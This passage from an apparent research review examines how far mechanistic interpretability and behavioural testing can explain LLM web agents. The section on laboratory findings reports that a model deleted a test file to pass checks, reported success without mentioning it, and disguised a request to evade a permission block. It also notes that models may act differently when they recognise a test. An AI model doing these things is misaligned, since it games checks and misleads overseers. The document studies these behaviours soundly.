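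In pythia-1b, by contrast, 18 neurons and one attention head account for about four fifths of subject-verb agreement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Yao and colleagues found that circuit by ranking individual neurons, while Aghzal and colleagues changed only whole heads and whole MLP layers. If a few dozen neurons spread across several layers caused the web agent's mistake, these interventions could easily have missed them. The result shows that the mistake doesn't depend in any simple way on a few heads or MLP layers, but it doesn't rule out a circuit made of smaller parts.

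### Which part of the prompt is responsible?

Patching gave a clearer result for the input than for the components. Aghzal and colleagues took steps in which the model had wrongly begun to name a "Search" element and added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The average probability of "Search" fell to 0.325 when they corrupted the action list, but stayed at about 0.67 or 0.68 when they corrupted the task description or the beginning of the action. So the list affects the model's choice even when the model chooses an element that isn't on it.

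They then copied activations from the original run back into the corrupted one to find where the lost information mattered. Restoring all the activations at one position in layer 27 recovered 0.36 of the probability, while restoring only a layer's attention output or MLP output recovered at most 0.075. Layer 27 is the network's last, so restoring it probably comes close to restoring the answer itself, and the result does little to show where the computation happens.

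It is also unclear what about the list misleads the model. In studies of factual recall, researchers can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" and watch the answer change from Paris to Rome. No replacement is as obvious in a list of links. The model might be reacting to the length of the list, the wording of one entry, or the absence of a suitable link, and patching the whole list can't separate these possibilities.

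The part of the prompt that mattered also varied between steps. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before, so its name appeared in the record of earlier steps as well as in the list. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list there, the model took the name from the record and made the same choice. A circuit for reading the list would therefore explain only some of the agent's valid actions, depending on what the agent had done before and how much of that the harness kept.

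This is a problem for anyone looking for a single circuit, but we would expect it under Burnston's contextualism. Researchers could sort the steps by where the information came from and look for a mechanism within each group. Aghzal and colleagues sorted the steps this way but didn't look for a separate mechanism in each group.

### Runs that do not stay matched

Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched prompts for patching by taking a valid first step, deleting the chosen action from the list, and running the model again. The model then failed in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, according to the project's web page, it chose another valid action.

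They then let both runs continue. At the next step, the runs chose the same action only 28.1% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages was 0.52, where identical pages score 1. The overlap rose to 0.63 one step later and 0.67 after that, but the runs never matched again. Activations from one run's third step can't sensibly replace those from the other's, because the model's input no longer contains the same page or history.

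The researchers compared each edited run with the original but not with an unedited rerun, the control Liu and Han called for when comparing harnesses. Two unedited runs might also diverge, because live websites change and a small difference in an early choice can grow. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the divergence came from deleting one action.

The result is also less discouraging for a single step than for a whole run. In the 38% of cases where the deletion caused a failure, the two first prompts differ by one list entry, which is close to the pairs that patching needs. A researcher could keep only these cases and study that first step in detail. This would help explain how the agent makes one wrong choice, but not what happens to it afterwards.

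### Predicting and correcting the mistake

The probe from the start of this report, with an AUC of 0.80, used activations from layer 18. Probes did better at the point where the model begins to name an element, where the signal was already strong in the first layer. Aghzal and colleagues take this as evidence that the model commits to the mistake before writing it.

The probe may instead be detecting pages on which mistakes are likely, such as pages with no search box. A model can be likely to fail on such a page before it has decided anything. A signal in the first layer has also undergone very little computation, so it may come almost directly from the text, for example from whether the model has just written that it will type or click. Bush and colleagues addressed a similar concern in Sokoban by training the same kind of probe on the board itself. The equivalent here would be a classifier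 trained only on the prompt and the words written so far.

Steering provides stronger evidence, because it changes the model's activations and not just the researcher's predictions. Aghzal and colleagues used the probe's weights w to push the activations h away from failure:

h′ = h − α (w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖

Here σ contains the standard deviation of each activation, which undoes the scaling used in training the probe. Dividing by the length ‖w/σ‖ leaves a direction of length 1, and α sets how hard to push. The best results came from layer 17, at the point where the model begins to name an element. The researchers then tested the same direction after changing the format of the action list from JSON, a notation for structured data, to a numbered list:

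| Strength α | Failures corrected, original format | Valid actions broken, original format | Failures corrected, new format | Valid actions broken, new format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At the rates in the last row for the original format, the share of failed actions would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%, and about half of the remaining failures would be new ones caused by the steering. Doubling the steering strength broke nearly every valid action.

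The exact figures need some caution. All the correction rates for the original format are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably included only 41 failures, of which the best setting corrected 35. That setting was also the best of 30 combinations of layer, position and strength. "Corrected" means only that the new action was on the list, so an agent looking for a Tesla would count as corrected if it clicked a link to the dealer's privacy policy, even though that wouldn't help it find the car.

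The harness comparisons left open whether an internal explanation found under one harness still holds under another. When the format changed here, the explanation held only in part. The tasks and available actions were the same, but a direction learned from one list format lost about a third of its effect when the list was written in another. It still reached 58.1%, far above the 8.9% from changing components, so it must capture something besides the format.

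One direction can correct most failures even though no group of components could. This can happen when many components each contribute a little to the same direction, much as the slow mode described earlier belonged to two variables jointly. A researcher can push along the direction without knowing what normally produces it. The push might correct failures without reversing their original cause, since a general tendency to copy from the list would have the same effect.

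Finally, Aghzal and colleagues looked for interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had already trained on the same model. It has 131,072 features, of which 64 are active at a time. They examined the ten features that differed most between failed and valid steps. Most of these made the model more likely to produce words unrelated to the mistake. This fits the team's doubts about autoencoders trained on ordinary text, but they tried only one, on the network's last layer, where activations mainly concern the next word. Steering had worked best around layers 17 and 18, so useful features may exist there.

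### Three assumptions and two kinds of failure

An earlier version of this work drew broader conclusions from the same experiments. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue that circuit methods depend on three assumptions and that agents violate all three.

Localisability is the assumption that a few components and a few positions in the input account for a behaviour. It can fail even if the inputs stay comparable from step to step, as the stationarity assumption requires, because an error can begin several steps before anything visibly goes wrong. If an agent takes a wrong turn at step 3 and fails at step 8, a researcher who examines step 8 will be studying the wrong computation. The closed-system assumption is that everything relevant happens inside the model. But a website may be down for maintenance, so the same internal computation can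 lead to success one day and failure the next.

The position paper also distinguishes surface-level from trajectory-level failures. A surface-level failure is a local error in what the model writes, such as a missing bracket in a command. A trajectory-level failure is an error in what the model decides to do, and may develop over many steps. In one example, a user asks for a footballer's statistics from ESPN's website, and the agent goes to Wikipedia instead, though every command it writes is correct. Aghzal and colleagues think present methods can explain some surface-level failures of agents, and some reasoning errors in models that don't act, but don't adequately explain agents' trajectory-level failures. They acknowledge that some failures will fall between the two kinds.

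The imaginary search box seems to be one of those. Aghzal and colleagues treat it as a trajectory-level failure because the command is well formed and expresses a plan that doesn't suit the site. But the mistake is visible in a single action. A harness could catch every case by checking the action against the list, then ask the model to try again, without anyone looking inside the network. None of the experiments traces a failure back through several steps to an earlier decision. They show that researchers struggle to explain one decision based on a long, messy prompt, and they barely address errors that build up gradually, such as an agent drifting from its goal.

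### Did anyone test the closed-system assumption?

The experiments provide evidence about localisability and stationarity, but none tests the closed-system assumption. The position paper supports its point about that assumption with examples such as the website under maintenance. The later paper drops this assumption from its list but still states that the model and the outside world jointly determine whether an agent fails.

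The mistake they chose could hardly have tested it, because at a single step the model is a closed system with respect to that mistake. The harness lists the available actions in the prompt, so the prompt and the weights together determine how likely the model is to write an action that isn't on the list. The page does affect whether an action is a failure, since typing into a search box is valid on a site that has one, but nothing the website does afterwards can change how likely the model was to write it.

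The experiment with the deleted action comes closer, because it shows that one choice changes the pages an agent sees later. But the two runs began with different prompts and so with different computations. A direct test would keep the computation the same and vary the website's response. A researcher could save two copies of the dealer's website and alter one so that the "Shop" link leads to a maintenance notice. The agent's activations would be identical in both copies up to the click, but the agent could go on to find the car only in the unaltered copy.

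Such a test would support the relational claim, and it would almost certainly succeed, for the same reason that moving the goal in a maze changes how often an unchanged policy reaches it. A more informative experiment would measure how much the website matters in practice. Researchers could run one agent on many versions of the same site and see how well signals inside the network predict which runs succeed. If the signals predicted success almost perfectly, the relational claim would still be true in principle but would matter little for that task.

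The results therefore support the practical claim more than the relational one. The failed component interventions and the uninformative autoencoder are shortcomings of particular tools applied to a particular network. The dependence on the list's format and the record of earlier steps is relevant to both claims. It shows that researchers must know the harness to interpret what they find inside the model, but not that they would still be missing something once they knew it.

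Some position papers make a similar recommendation without claiming to have tested it. For example, *Position: Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should explain an agent's trajectories and the interactions between its components as well as the model's internal mechanisms.

### Would better tools be enough?

Aghzal and colleagues argue that designing experiments more carefully would not be enough to explain agents with existing tools. They accept that these tools give partial insights, including several in their own results, but say the insights don't combine into an explanation that anyone can use to improve the agent. Testing components one by one quickly becomes impractical when many of them contribute to a behavior, and methods that compare matched cases stop working as the number of variables grows. They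 write that present methods can't handle this "(yet)", so they evidently regard it as an unsolved problem and not as a limit in principle.

The details of the study partly support the reply. The researchers didn't examine individual neurons or patch between the usable pairs of first steps. They also didn't train an autoencoder on an agent's own runs, which is one of the improvements they recommend, and they note that they used only a subset of the available methods. Distributed computations can also be explained in some cases. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how a Sokoban network builds its plans, although the plans are spread over more than half of its channels.

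The Sokoban work shows that careful analysis can succeed where computation is distributed. But a language model is much larger than the Sokoban network, and its memory isn't laid out like a board, so the same amount of care may not be enough for a web agent.

The study also covers only one small model and one kind of mistake. Aghzal and colleagues expect the same difficulties with robots, coding agents and agents that call tools, but they base this on other researchers' descriptions of how such agents fail, not on experiments on the agents' internals. A larger model might organise the choice of a link more cleanly or spread it over even more components.

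### What laboratories find inside their own agents

AI companies have applied internal methods to far more capable agents than Qwen2.5-7B, and some of their results are more encouraging. They publish these results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) used sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another on a given prompt, and activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

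Anthropic's most detailed cases come from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in April 2026. In one, the model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic examined the run with an activation verbaliser, a tool that describes activations in words. The model never wrote about grading, but the verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". An autoencoder feature associated with knowingly breaking rules was also active during the deletion.

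In another case, the harness stopped an early version of the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time, even where the model's written reasoning was ambiguous. Anthropic also reports that internal analyses of a later model, Claude Mythos 5, indicate that when it takes some reckless actions, it is aware that they are transgressive.

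These readings concern how a model interprets its own action, which Aghzal and colleagues could not learn from their autoencoder. They can also track a state over part of a run. When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed a task, representations of desperation grew stronger, then weakened once the model had found a way to cheat the test. But such readings don't establish a cause, and Anthropic did not test whether the model's apparent thoughts about a grader affected what it did. Anthropic's autoencoder also had no feature for awareness of a grader, which Anthropic attributes to the autoencoder's limits. In the deletion case, the prompt mentioned a reward for passing tests, so an attentive reader of the transcript might also have suspected that the model was thinking about a grader.

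Anthropic has better causal evidence about models that recognise when someone is testing them. Researchers found directions in the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview that represent being tested or monitored, and weakened them during automated behavioural audits. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by helping simulated users with harmful requests. Random directions had smaller effects or none distinguishable from chance. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the same system card, also reports that positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. As with the web agent, researchers could change the model's behaviour by pushing along a direction without having traced the circuit that produces the behaviour.

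Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how much such tools add to reading what an agent wrote. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours of language models, edited the prompts, and sampled the models again to see which edits changed the behaviour. In one case, a model made a coding mistake that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent it. The researchers then asked another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the effect of each edit. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a tool that describes activations in words.

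None of the tools improved the predictions for either target model or for any of the three families of predictor. The tools usually detected the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript, and the tools almost never indicated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Their output helped the predictor in some cases and misled it in others.

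This is strong evidence for the practical claim, and it comes partly from researchers at a company that relies on these tools. But most of the behaviours were simpler than those in system cards, and an average over thousands of cases could hide a few in which a tool reveals something nobody would have found in the text. The tools may also help find suspicious runs among many, even if they don't explain them. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. For the deleted test file, a researcher could remove the sentence about reward from the prompt, run the task many times, and count how often the model still deletes the file.

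## Studying behaviour across environments, and what that cannot show

Researchers could run the experiment with the deleted test file without looking inside the model. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think such experiments should usually come before studying internal parts, because behaviour in the right surroundings shows what the parts are for.

### The electric fish

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, made this case against much of their own field. They accept that recording from neurons and switching them on or off can establish causes, but they think researchers usually have to analyse an animal's behaviour first to understand what the neurons are doing. They repeat David Marr's remark that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers. Someone who already knows that birds fly by flapping their wings can ask useful questions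 about feathers.

Krakauer and colleagues give the example of the weakly electric fish, which surrounds itself with an oscillating electric field and finds objects in the dark by sensing how they distort it. When two fish with the same frequency meet, they change their frequencies to avoid jamming each other. In 1963 Watanabe and Takeda found a way to produce this response in a small tank, by picking up a fish's own field, shifting its frequency slightly and playing it back. This precise control over the signal later let Walter Heiligenberg trace the response from sensory input to motor output. Krakauer and colleagues call this perhaps the most complete understanding of any vertebrate circuit.

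Researchers kept studying these fish with signals that covered the whole body, which the fish interpret as communication from other fish. Prey distort the field over only a small patch of skin. This difference became clear after researchers tracked the fish in three dimensions as they hunted, then calculated the signals that reached the brain. When researchers applied similar local signals, they found a filtering system in the hindbrain that treats them differently from whole-body signals.

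According to *Novel Functions of Feedback in Electrosensory Processing*, prey and other fish both alter the strength of a weakly electric fish's electric field, and receptors scattered over its skin detect the changes. *Spatial Acuity and Prey Detection in Weakly Electric Fish* describes feedback in the hindbrain that could cancel a signal spread evenly over the body and so make a signal on a small patch of skin stand out. A physiologist who tested only whole-body signals would have had little chance of noticing this effect on local signals.

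The example supports studying behaviour before looking for circuits more than it supports a limit on what circuits can explain. The filter is part of a circuit, and researchers who had the right stimulus could find it. Someone might have tried small signals without watching a fish hunt, but there are endless stimuli to try, and watching the hunt showed researchers which ones mattered.

Complete access to a system's parts doesn't remove this problem. Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games. They disabled transistors, recorded activity and looked for patterns across the whole chip, but didn't come close to discovering its basic design, a repeated cycle of fetching an instruction, decoding it and carrying it out. Krakauer and colleagues, who discuss this experiment, point out that the "behaviour" in it was ten seconds of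 activity with nobody playing. They think an engineer who began with what the chip must do during a game would have made more progress, although the experiment didn't test that.

The Sokoban research roughly followed the order they recommend. Bush and colleagues knew that the network solved more levels when it had extra time, which gave them a reason to look inside it for a plan.

Behaviour may still not reveal the mechanism behind it, as another example from Krakauer and colleagues shows. Barn owls and gerbils both need to locate sounds in the dark. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could do this by delaying the signals from the two ears by different amounts and detecting when they coincide. Later experiments largely confirmed his proposal in barn owls, but gerbils turned out to use a different algorithm and circuit. Measuring only how well each animal located sounds would not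 have revealed this difference.

### Belief, acceptance and context

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, apply the argument to language models and criticise research that looks inside a model for states such as beliefs. In a typical study, researchers train a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's activations. If the probe also works on new sentences, they conclude that the model represents truth. Some philosophers would count such a representation as a belief if it is usually accurate, fits with the model's other representations, occurs across many topics and guides what the model does.

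Friedman and Duede reply that much of this evidence would also fit a different state, which the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. For example, a traveller who believes her train will be on time may still plan for a delay if she has a flight to catch. Without the flight, she would plan for the train to arrive on time. The stakes change what she accepts but not what she believes, which depends on evidence such as the departure board. Both states guide action and can concern any subject, so a probe could succeed with either.

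Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary the stakes and the evidence. Suppose a shopping agent treats a price on a web page as correct. A researcher could change the stakes by asking it to buy either a pencil or a car, and change the evidence by adding a second page with a different price. If the agent relies on the price for the pencil but checks it for the car, this suggests acceptance.

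Even this result would not be decisive, because a belief that falls short of certainty could produce the same behaviour. Someone who is 95% sure of a price has good reason to check it before buying a car, but very little reason before buying a pencil. A reliable internal measure of the agent's confidence would help. If confidence stayed the same while the checking changed, the stakes would probably be affecting how the agent used its belief rather than the belief itself.

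The argument therefore shows only that a probe from a single context can't separate belief from acceptance. Probes may still help, because researchers can test them across contexts too. Friedman and Duede mention a truth probe, trained by Azaria and Mitchell on affirmative statements, that failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later found two directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. In this case, varying the input led to a better account of the internals. Friedman and Duede agree that internal methods can produce important results, but doubt that these will be the largest part of the explanation.

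They treat a language model's environment as a conversation and list four ways to vary it. Researchers can change the model's training or its standing instructions. They can change the prompt, from the kind of request down to the word order. They can give the model different tools, which changes the actions available to it. They can also change how much of the earlier conversation stays in the context window, and what that conversation contains.

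This notion of an environment is broad, since it includes retraining, which changes the policy itself, and the harness, which supplies the tools and the context. The list leaves out how the world responds to an action, such as which page appears after a click, though Friedman and Duede don't claim it is complete. For an agent on live websites, this fifth kind of variation could matter as much as the other four.

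As an example of their approach, Friedman and Duede describe work by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about subjects such as a ban on single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about a subject, their stated opinions shifted significantly, and so did their choices. The experiment varied what the models had read and discussed, but to separate belief from acceptance, it would also have had to vary the consequences of the choice. Friedman and Duede think the result is useful either way, because anyone who deploys such a model needs to know that a long conversation can change what it does.

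They also want tests to be what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls severe, meaning that a model without the ability being tested would almost certainly fail. They admit that passing in one context doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in another. This makes progress slow, which they regard as appropriate caution.

### What the behavioural programmes would measure

Two groups of computer scientists have proposed research programmes for studying how AI agents behave across environments. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) propose measuring an agent's own tendencies, such as its biases and how rationally it plays economic games. They would also measure how it responds to constraints such as local customs and laws, and how it adapts to feedback from opponents, partners and users.

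Zhang and colleagues compare a model's relation to behaviour with a brain's relation to action, calling the model "a substrate that enables but does not determine". This resembles the non-determination claim, but it is about the model alone. They attribute the rest of the behaviour to the agent's memory, tools, history and surroundings, so their view is a version of the relational claim.

Much of the evidence they collect on individual agents comes from asking language models questions, such as multiple-choice questions about local culture. These tests can reveal a tendency, but the model's answers don't affect what it faces next. In other studies they cite, the agents' actions do affect what they face next. In one, agents in a simulated physical world learned to use movable objects as tools without being told what the objects were for.

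Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, start from the problem that different strategies can earn the same score. Suppose two coding agents both make every test pass. One has repaired the underlying fault, and the other has written in the answers that the tests expect. If π₁ and π₂ are their policies and M is the score, then M(π₁) = M(π₂), even though the agents differ in some property φ that matters, such as whether the repair is sound. A behavioural test is a measurement B, taken from the agents' trajectories, for which

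φ(π₁) ≠ φ(π₂) implies B(π₁) ≠ B(π₂)

The measurement must therefore differ whenever the property does. For the coding agents, it might involve the size of each edit and how general the new code is.

Cherep and colleagues would take such measurements from sequences of actions, from controlled changes to the environment, and from groups of agents that respond to one another. To make the controlled changes, they have built software that sits between an agent and a website and alters the pages before the agent receives them. In a simulated choice between products, it can change a price, a rating or a persuasive label while keeping everything else the same. They report that current agents were far more sensitive than people to all these changes. The same method could produce the two versions of a car dealer's site needed to test the closed-system assumption directly.

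They also cite a case from simulated walking, in which a simple rhythm generator that used no sensor input was competitive with trained networks on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the networks got much worse and the rhythm generator kept working. In the maze with a blocked passage, by contrast, the machine without sensors failed. Equal scores in one environment therefore don't show which of two agents will perform better after a change, because that depends on what changes.

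Cherep and colleagues see their programme as complementing mechanistic interpretability. They expect behavioural tests to identify a pattern and internal methods to show how the network produces it.

### Is running the agent the only way to predict it?

Testing an agent's behaviour requires running it, which may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Researchers could avoid this if they could predict its behaviour from the network's internals. In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter Park (2022) doubts that they will be able to do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as general as a person's. He thinks such an agent and its environment will plausibly form a computationally irreducible system. If so, the most efficient way to predict what the agent will do is to run it in that exact environment.

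Park takes the term "computationally irreducible" from work on ecosystems by Beckage and colleagues. A system is irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without working through the steps in between. The solar system isn't irreducible, because astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be long before it gets there. An irreducible system need not involve chance, and may follow simple rules from a known starting point.

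An arithmetic puzzle illustrates the idea. You start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. This takes 10 steps from 26, 111 steps from 27 and 18 steps from 28. Nobody knows a formula for the number of steps, so people find it by carrying them out, though nobody has proved that no formula exists. It is still very safe to predict that a given starting number will eventually reach 1, because every number anyone has tried has done so.

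Park likewise has no proof that any AI agent is irreducible. He argues by analogy with ecosystems, where it is hard to say in advance which features of the surroundings will matter, many parts interact, and organisms can create situations that never existed before. The same could be true of an agent on the web. But the analogy can't show whether there is a shortcut for predicting a particular agent's behaviour, and for some simple agents there clearly is. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.8 gives how often the agent at the two junctions reaches its goal, and probes can read many of the Sokoban network's moves before it makes them.

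Park's other evidence is the Human Brain Project, a very expensive attempt to simulate a human brain, which he thinks failed because brains are irreducible. In a comment on the essay, Beren, who has worked in neuroscience, suggests mismanagement and overoptimistic goals as another explanation. Beren adds that researchers can read and change every activation in an artificial network, but not in a brain. Park had already replied to this kind of objection that better access speeds up the work but doesn't remove irreducibility. That is correct if the system is irreducible, but whether it is remains in dispute.

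Coarse predictions may still be possible when detailed ones are not. Another commenter, Erik, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people. Nobody can predict its individual moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Beckage and colleagues give similar examples from nature. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and ecologists can predict a forest's mix of species fairly well without knowing which tree will fill a particular gap.

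Park accepts this, but expects such predictions to be limited in scope and doubts that predictions from internal data will hold in unfamiliar environments. One reply is that predictability comes in degrees, and calling systems reducible or irreducible hides this. Chemists also use simplified models, which often work well on new cases.

People often need only a coarse prediction. Someone who sends an agent shopping wants to know whether it will stay within budget, and rarely cares which links it clicks. If the harness refuses every payment that would exceed the budget, anyone can predict that the agent will stay within it, without running the agent or studying its network.

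If Park were right, his argument would also count against much behavioural testing. A test in one environment is useful mainly because it helps predict what an agent will do in others, and Park's argument gives no more reason to think we can make that prediction from the test than from the agent's network. On the live web, we can also rarely test an agent in an exact copy of its future environment, because other people keep changing the pages.

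Irreducibility would make the practical claim more durable, because even better tools might never predict behaviour in detail. But it wouldn't support the non-determination claim. In the arithmetic puzzle, the starting number and the rule determine every step, even though nobody has found a faster way to count the steps than working through each one.

### Two agents alike until something changes

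Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an agent's past behaviour determines what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a model of causes and effects, and that it chooses the best decision according to that model. They also assume that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every decision in the environment where people have observed it. The observers know those probabilities and can see how well each decision turned out, but they can't see the model. They also can't give the agent new goals, whereas researchers can in the theorem about world models.

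In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The result also depends on the patient's blood pressure, which in this simplified world is either 0 or 1. There are five equally common types of patient, and observers can't tell the types apart. In the table, 1 means that a treatment succeeds and 0 that it fails. The last two columns give what two possible agents expect if a second drug holds everybody's blood pressure at 1:

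| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual result (A, B) | First agent expects (A, B) | Second agent expects (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The agents agree about the usual results, so both prefer B, and their behaviour with ordinary patients cannot distinguish them. They disagree about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure the second drug would change. When that drug is in use, the first agent still chooses B, but the second switches to A.

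Observers can still put limits on the success rates in the agent's model. The drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, who are 40% of patients. B succeeds for both types and A for only one. Whatever the agent expects for the other 60%, its model must give B a success rate between 0.4 and 1, and A a rate between 0.2 and 0.8. B's advantage over A in the model is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive numbers, observers can't rule out either treatment.

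Bellot and colleagues give a general formula for such limits. When the agent has no other information about the patient, the smallest possible advantage of B is

P(pressure 1 and success | B) + P(pressure 1 and failure | A) − 1

which here is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. They proved that the limit is tight, so some model that fits every observation actually reaches it. The second agent is such a case.

The limits are more useful when the new situation was already common. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of patients usually have a blood pressure of 1. Suppose also that 80% of all patients have this blood pressure and would be treated successfully by B, while only 40% have it and would be treated successfully by A. After the change, B's success rate would be at least 80% and A's at most 50%, so the agent would certainly choose B.

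Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range further. But if people know that something about blood pressure will change and don't know how, past behaviour rules out nothing. Small errors in the agent's model also widen the range. If the model's probabilities can differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total variation (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions), B's minimum advantage in the original example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. And if the agent pursues a hidden goal with no known relation to the results people can see, its behaviour gives no information about its choice in the new environment.

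The theorem also limits the behavioural tests that Cherep and colleagues define. If the property of interest is which treatment an agent will choose once the second drug is in use, no measurement on ordinary patients can satisfy their condition. A behavioural test with the second drug would distinguish the two agents immediately, but someone has to think of that environment and try it, or learn about the agent in another way. Bellot and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to missing information about the agent's internal mechanisms, and they show that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range.

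Behavioural tests can also miss rare failures. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 test runs. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in use, as Anthropic's experiments on Claude Mythos Preview suggest.

### Changing the environment and the network together

Researchers can combine the two approaches by changing the environment and an internal component in the same experiment. Suppose they suspect that one direction in a web agent's activations makes it look for a search box. They prepare two versions of a car dealer's website, one with a search box and one without. On each version they run the agent 200 times as it is and 200 times with the direction removed, and count how often it finds the right car. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

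| Website | Direction intact | Direction removed | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With search box | 80% | 50% | −30 points |
| Without search box | 40% | 60% | +20 points |

Averaged over the two sites, removing the direction lowers success by only 5 points, so a researcher who pooled the runs might conclude that it hardly matters. In fact it matters a great deal on both sites, in opposite ways. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

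(−30) − (+20) = −50 points

With 200 runs in each cell, the margin of error from chance variation is about 13 points either way, so this figure is clearly different from zero.

The same table also shows that the effect of the environment depends on the network. Without the search box, the intact agent scores 40 points lower, but the altered agent scores 10 points higher. Someone who changed only the website would have seen the 40-point drop and might have blamed the website. Much of the drop comes from a habit of the intact agent that suits only the site with the search box.

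If removing the direction had lowered success by 30 points on both sites, the interaction would have been zero. The agent could still have succeeded more often on one site than the other, but researchers could have described the direction's contribution without specifying the site.

An interaction can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose removal lowered success from 50% to 20% on one site and from 5% to 2% on another. The drops would differ by 27 percentage points, but both would be 60% reductions. A reversal like the one in the table is more convincing, because a loss on one site and a gain on the other are different effects on any scale.

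The experiment needs controls. Removing a random direction of similar size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. If researchers use mean ablation and most of the averaged inputs came from pages with search boxes, the replacement value might signal to the agent that the site without a search box has one. Researchers would also need to restart every run from the same saved copy of the website, since changes to a live site could look like effects of the intervention.

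A stronger test would be to predict the result for a third site before running the agent there. If the direction makes the agent look for a search box, removing the direction should help the agent on a site whose search box is broken. A correct prediction would support an explanation that draws on both the network and its environment. If the prediction failed, the researchers might have mislabelled the direction, or another part of the network might be producing the same behaviour on that site.

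Aghzal and colleagues' steering experiment partly fits this design, because they applied the same intervention under two formats for the action list. But they varied only the harness, not the website's responses, and they didn't measure whether the agent eventually completed its task.

The combined design could also help with the two medical agents, if researchers could find where an agent represents blood pressure. Before anyone takes the second drug, they could patch in the value 1 for patients whose pressure is 0 and see which treatment the agent then prefers. But the agent has seen a pressure of 1 only in patients of types 1 and 4, so the patch might lead it to infer that it is treating one of those types, rather than a different type of patient whose pressure a drug has changed. To check which inference it had made, researchers would need to test the agent on at least a few patients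 who were taking the drug.
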